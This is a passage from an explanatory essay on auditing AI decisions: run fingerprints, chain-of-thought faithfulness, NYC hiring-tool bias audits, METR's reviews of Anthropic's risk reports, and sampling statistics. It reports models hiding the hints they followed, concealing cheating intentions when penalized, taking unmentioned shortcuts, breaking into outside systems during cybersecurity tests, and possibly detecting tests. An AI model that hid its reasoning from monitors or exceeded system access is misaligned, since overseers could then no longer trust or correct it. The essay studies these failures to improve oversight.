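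Another approach is to accept small differences. TOPLOC, a method published by the company Prime Intellect in 2025, stores a fingerprint of the model's intermediate results, using about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who runs the model again can check whether the new results are close enough to the fingerprint. In the company's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The check requires a copy of the model, so an applicant couldn't do it, but a regulator could.

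Even a perfect proof of one run doesn't show that it was the only run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a phone company that wanted to refuse someone could ask the model ten times and keep the one refusal. Kroll and colleagues discuss the same problem for lotteries, such as the one the US government uses to award some visas. They propose that the organization commit in advance to the starting point of its random number generator, then combine it with a number it can't control, such as the result of a public dice roll. The same method would work for a language model if the company had to use the first answer.

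### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

All of these methods can establish that a particular model refused CK, but not why. A language model can also write down its reasoning, for example that it refused her because one of her last four bills was late. This record looks most like what the CJEU asked for, because it is short, in plain language and about her, but the late bill may not have caused the refusal.

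The operator can test whether a fact affected the refusal by changing only that fact and running the model again. Suppose the model refuses CK's application in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 30 of 100 when the postcode is changed to one from a wealthier district. The postcode then accounts for about 50 of the 80 refusals. If the model's reasoning mentions the postcode in only four of the 80, its stated reasons are usually incomplete. The same test can check the reasons the model does give. If they include the late bill, but the model refuses just as often without it, the bill didn't affect the decision.

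Anthropic used this approach in 2025. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In another experiment, they trained a model on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases.

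Researchers can also compare a model's explanation with its internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying the 1. The model had presumably learned that explanation from human texts and learned its actual method separately. An explanation written after the answer deserves less trust than reasoning written before it, which could at least have influenced the answer.

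These are old models, and current ones may be more forthcoming. But training can easily make a model's reasoning less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for writing about plans to cheat on coding tasks. It kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions, so they recommended against putting strong pressure on written reasoning. Google later did this by accident, when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.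 Google cites this as an example of why it, too, avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

Written reasoning is more reliable when the model can't do the task without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had great difficulty hiding their intentions when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. A plan to break into a computer network would probably have to appear in the text. Deciding on a €10 phone contract from a handful of facts is much easier, and a model could use the postcode without mentioning it.

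Requiring companies to explain their decisions could make this worse if they treat the requirement as a matter of wording. A phone operator would rather not tell customers that their postcodes counted against them. If it trains its model to leave postcodes out of its explanations, customers may find nothing to object to in the letters, even though the decisions are as unfair as before. A regulator could detect this by changing the postcodes and running the applications again, but not by reading the letters alone.

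## Audits of hiring tools and of AI companies

An audit is an examination of a system or organization against stated criteria by someone outside the operator's team. A regulator who changes the postcodes on applications and runs them again is carrying out an audit. In some audits the criteria are formulas, which leave the auditor little to decide. New York City has required audits of this kind for automated hiring tools since July 2023. Audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models depend almost entirely on the auditor's judgement.

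### The impact ratio

New York's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two:

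impact ratio = (the group's selection rate) / (the highest selection rate of any group)

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool recommends 60 of the men (30%) and 36 of the women (24%). The ratio for men is 30/30 = 1, and the ratio for women is 24/30 = 0.8.

Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law creates no obligations when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although rejected candidates might then sue under other laws.

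Two auditors with the same data will get the same ratio. The calculation is so mechanical that the auditing firm Eticas has written software for it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe this work in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* and list data reliability among the problems they ran into. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, for example, so the ratio may describe only those who did.

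Another problem is that in a small group, a single decision can change the ratio substantially. If the tool selects 30% of white men and three of ten Asian women, the ratio for Asian women is 1. If it had selected only two of the ten, the ratio would be 0.67.

The auditor also has to decide what to test. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process. If a tool recommends men and women at the same rate but a recruiter interviews only the men, the ratio for women is 1 if the audit covers only the tool and 0 if it covers the whole process.

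### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio does not measure whether the tool chose the best candidates. A tool that picks people at random will get ratios close to 1 if the groups are large. A tool that recommends the strongest men and the weakest women will too, as long as it recommends men and women at the same rate. Measuring quality would require knowing how well the rejected candidates would have done the job, which the employer never finds out.

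For tools that give each candidate a score instead of a yes or no, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group get 20 points, the other men get 95 and the other women get 60. The median is between 20 and 60, so half of each group scores above it and both ratios are 1. But if the employer interviews the 50 highest scorers, all of them will be men.

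The required audit also doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool would treat the same person differently under another name. An auditor can test this by changing only the name on an application, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* proposes for language models.

### Employers that publish nothing

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues describe how 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

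The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets these criteria. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may use one in a way the law doesn't cover, or may be violating the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

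Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but these audits may be as unrepresentative as the insurance denials that patients appeal. An employer that gets a bad result has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to its tool and to publish nothing.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

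The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases. The law's formula for calculating ratios leaves little room for disagreement, but the reviewers were trying to establish which companies had to use it, and that takes judgement and information that employers don't have to publish.

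The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In 2026 the New York City Council also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, which orders research into how such tools affect employees. A study won't stop employers from exempting themselves. The city could instead require every large employer to declare which hiring software it uses and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the declarations, including those from employers that claim to be exempt.

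### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Nobody has a formula for the risk that an AI company's models will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August 2026, assesses several such risks, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. It breaks its argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report concludes that the overall risk is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic's previous report rated the risk "very low".

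Even if someone defined words like "unlikely" precisely enough for a proof checker, people would still have to weigh test results, experience with earlier models and gaps in the evidence to judge whether the eight claims are true.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged whether its evidence supported its claims but collected no evidence of their own. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after feedback from the company, but none of its conclusions.

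METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. This makes the agreement much less reassuring, because models are becoming more capable. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

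The statement "METR agrees that the risk is low" leaves out most of this. Unlike an impact ratio of 0.8, which means the same thing whoever calculates it, a judgement like METR's is hard to interpret without the reasons behind it.

METR had more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

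Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, along with company computers and a place to work. This access lets them look for evidence that the company did not think to include in a report. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news article (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

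### Auditors under the White House accord

Most AI companies have not allowed this much outside scrutiny, but outside audits may soon become more common. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to give people confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend". The companies' boards are to review the auditors' reports independently (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

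The accord did not come with dates, but the companies agreed on some in December:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
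| January 31, 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

One purpose of the controls, in the White House's words, is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). An auditor could test this fairly directly, for example by checking whether a model can reach the internet from a test that is supposed to be isolated. "Monitoring model safety" is much vaguer, and an auditor could do it thoroughly or hardly at all.

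The companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards in place. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor has examined any of its models.

A label that describes how thorough an audit was would make such commitments easier to compare. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI companies in general and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

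The levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is. A company could pass a brief audit and fail a deeper one without changing anything. METR's October review was based on a single document and would presumably rank low on such a scale. Staff with permanent access could provide much stronger assurance. Without a scale, a company could truthfully announce after either kind of review that an outside organization had reviewed it.

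### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as most companies do for financial audits. An auditor who reports bad news therefore risks losing the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment that measured how much auditors' incentives can matter. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have their pollution audited, and they normally chose and paid the auditors themselves. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and remeasured some of the pollution to check their reports. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

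Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, although the true figure was often above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories responded by polluting less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The repeat measurements probably helped a lot, but they would be harder to do at AI companies, because no instrument can measure misalignment the way one can measure a chimney's emissions. Lenient auditors would therefore be harder to catch, so an auditor's independence may matter more.

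METR avoids part of the problem. It has said in the past that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it still isn't independent. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict of interest.

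The public record suggests that these ties haven't kept METR from criticizing Anthropic. Besides its doubts in October and November, METR had concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February report, that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. But outsiders can't know what METR would have written without the ties, and such ties are hard to avoid because few people have the right expertise.

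Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. Participation was also voluntary for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could escape human control. A law could give auditors a right of access and let a regulator assign them, with the companies paying into a common fund, which would come close to what the researchers did in Gujarat.

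### What a clean sample shows

Even an independent auditor can't inspect every decision a widely used AI makes, so auditors usually check a random sample. If they check n decisions and find no errors, they can calculate an upper limit on the error rate.

Suppose the true error rate is p. Each randomly chosen decision is correct with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n are correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

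This equals 5% when p is about 3/n. If the error rate were any higher, fewer than one sample in 20 would come back clean. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. (This describes how often the method goes wrong. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this particular system is below the limit.)

For 3,000 clean checks, the limit is

3/3,000 = 0.1%,

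which still allows about 1,000 errors in a million decisions. To get the limit down to one error in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean checks. Where someone can specify the error, as with paying the same refund twice, a proof about the software can rule it out for every decision, subject to the proof's assumptions.

The calculation requires a random sample from all the decisions in question. It fails if the company picks the cases or if the auditor samples from an incomplete list. Anthropic ran into the second problem in July 2026, when it searched for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search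 missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company discovered them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. A random sample of the original 141,000, however large, would have given no information about the missing set.

An audit's result also depends on the system staying the same. If an employer's software supplier releases a new version the day after an audit, the result may not apply to it, although Local Law 144 lets the employer rely on an audit for a year. Sampling can miss errors that come in bursts. A faulty update might spoil every decision for one afternoon in June, and an auditor who had sampled only decisions from March would not see those errors.

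AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. An auditor can reduce the problem by sampling decisions the system has already made about real people, if the company has kept adequate logs.

Finally, the reviewers have to recognize an error when they see one. If they notice only a share s of the errors, then a check reveals an error with probability s × p, and the limit becomes

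p < 3/(s × n).

Reviewers who notice only a quarter of the errors can check 3,000 decisions, find nothing wrong, and still have to allow for about 4,000 errors per million decisions. If they never notice a certain kind of error, the sample provides no upper limit on how often it occurs.

One way to estimate s is to check how many known errors reviewers find. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might do worse on incidents that look different.

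Researchers can also test an audit by planting a problem for it to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. The other three could also examine its internal workings and training data, and they succeeded. Experiments like this address METR's main doubt about Anthropic's methods better than many more clean transcripts would, although a model deliberately trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that came to do so by accident.
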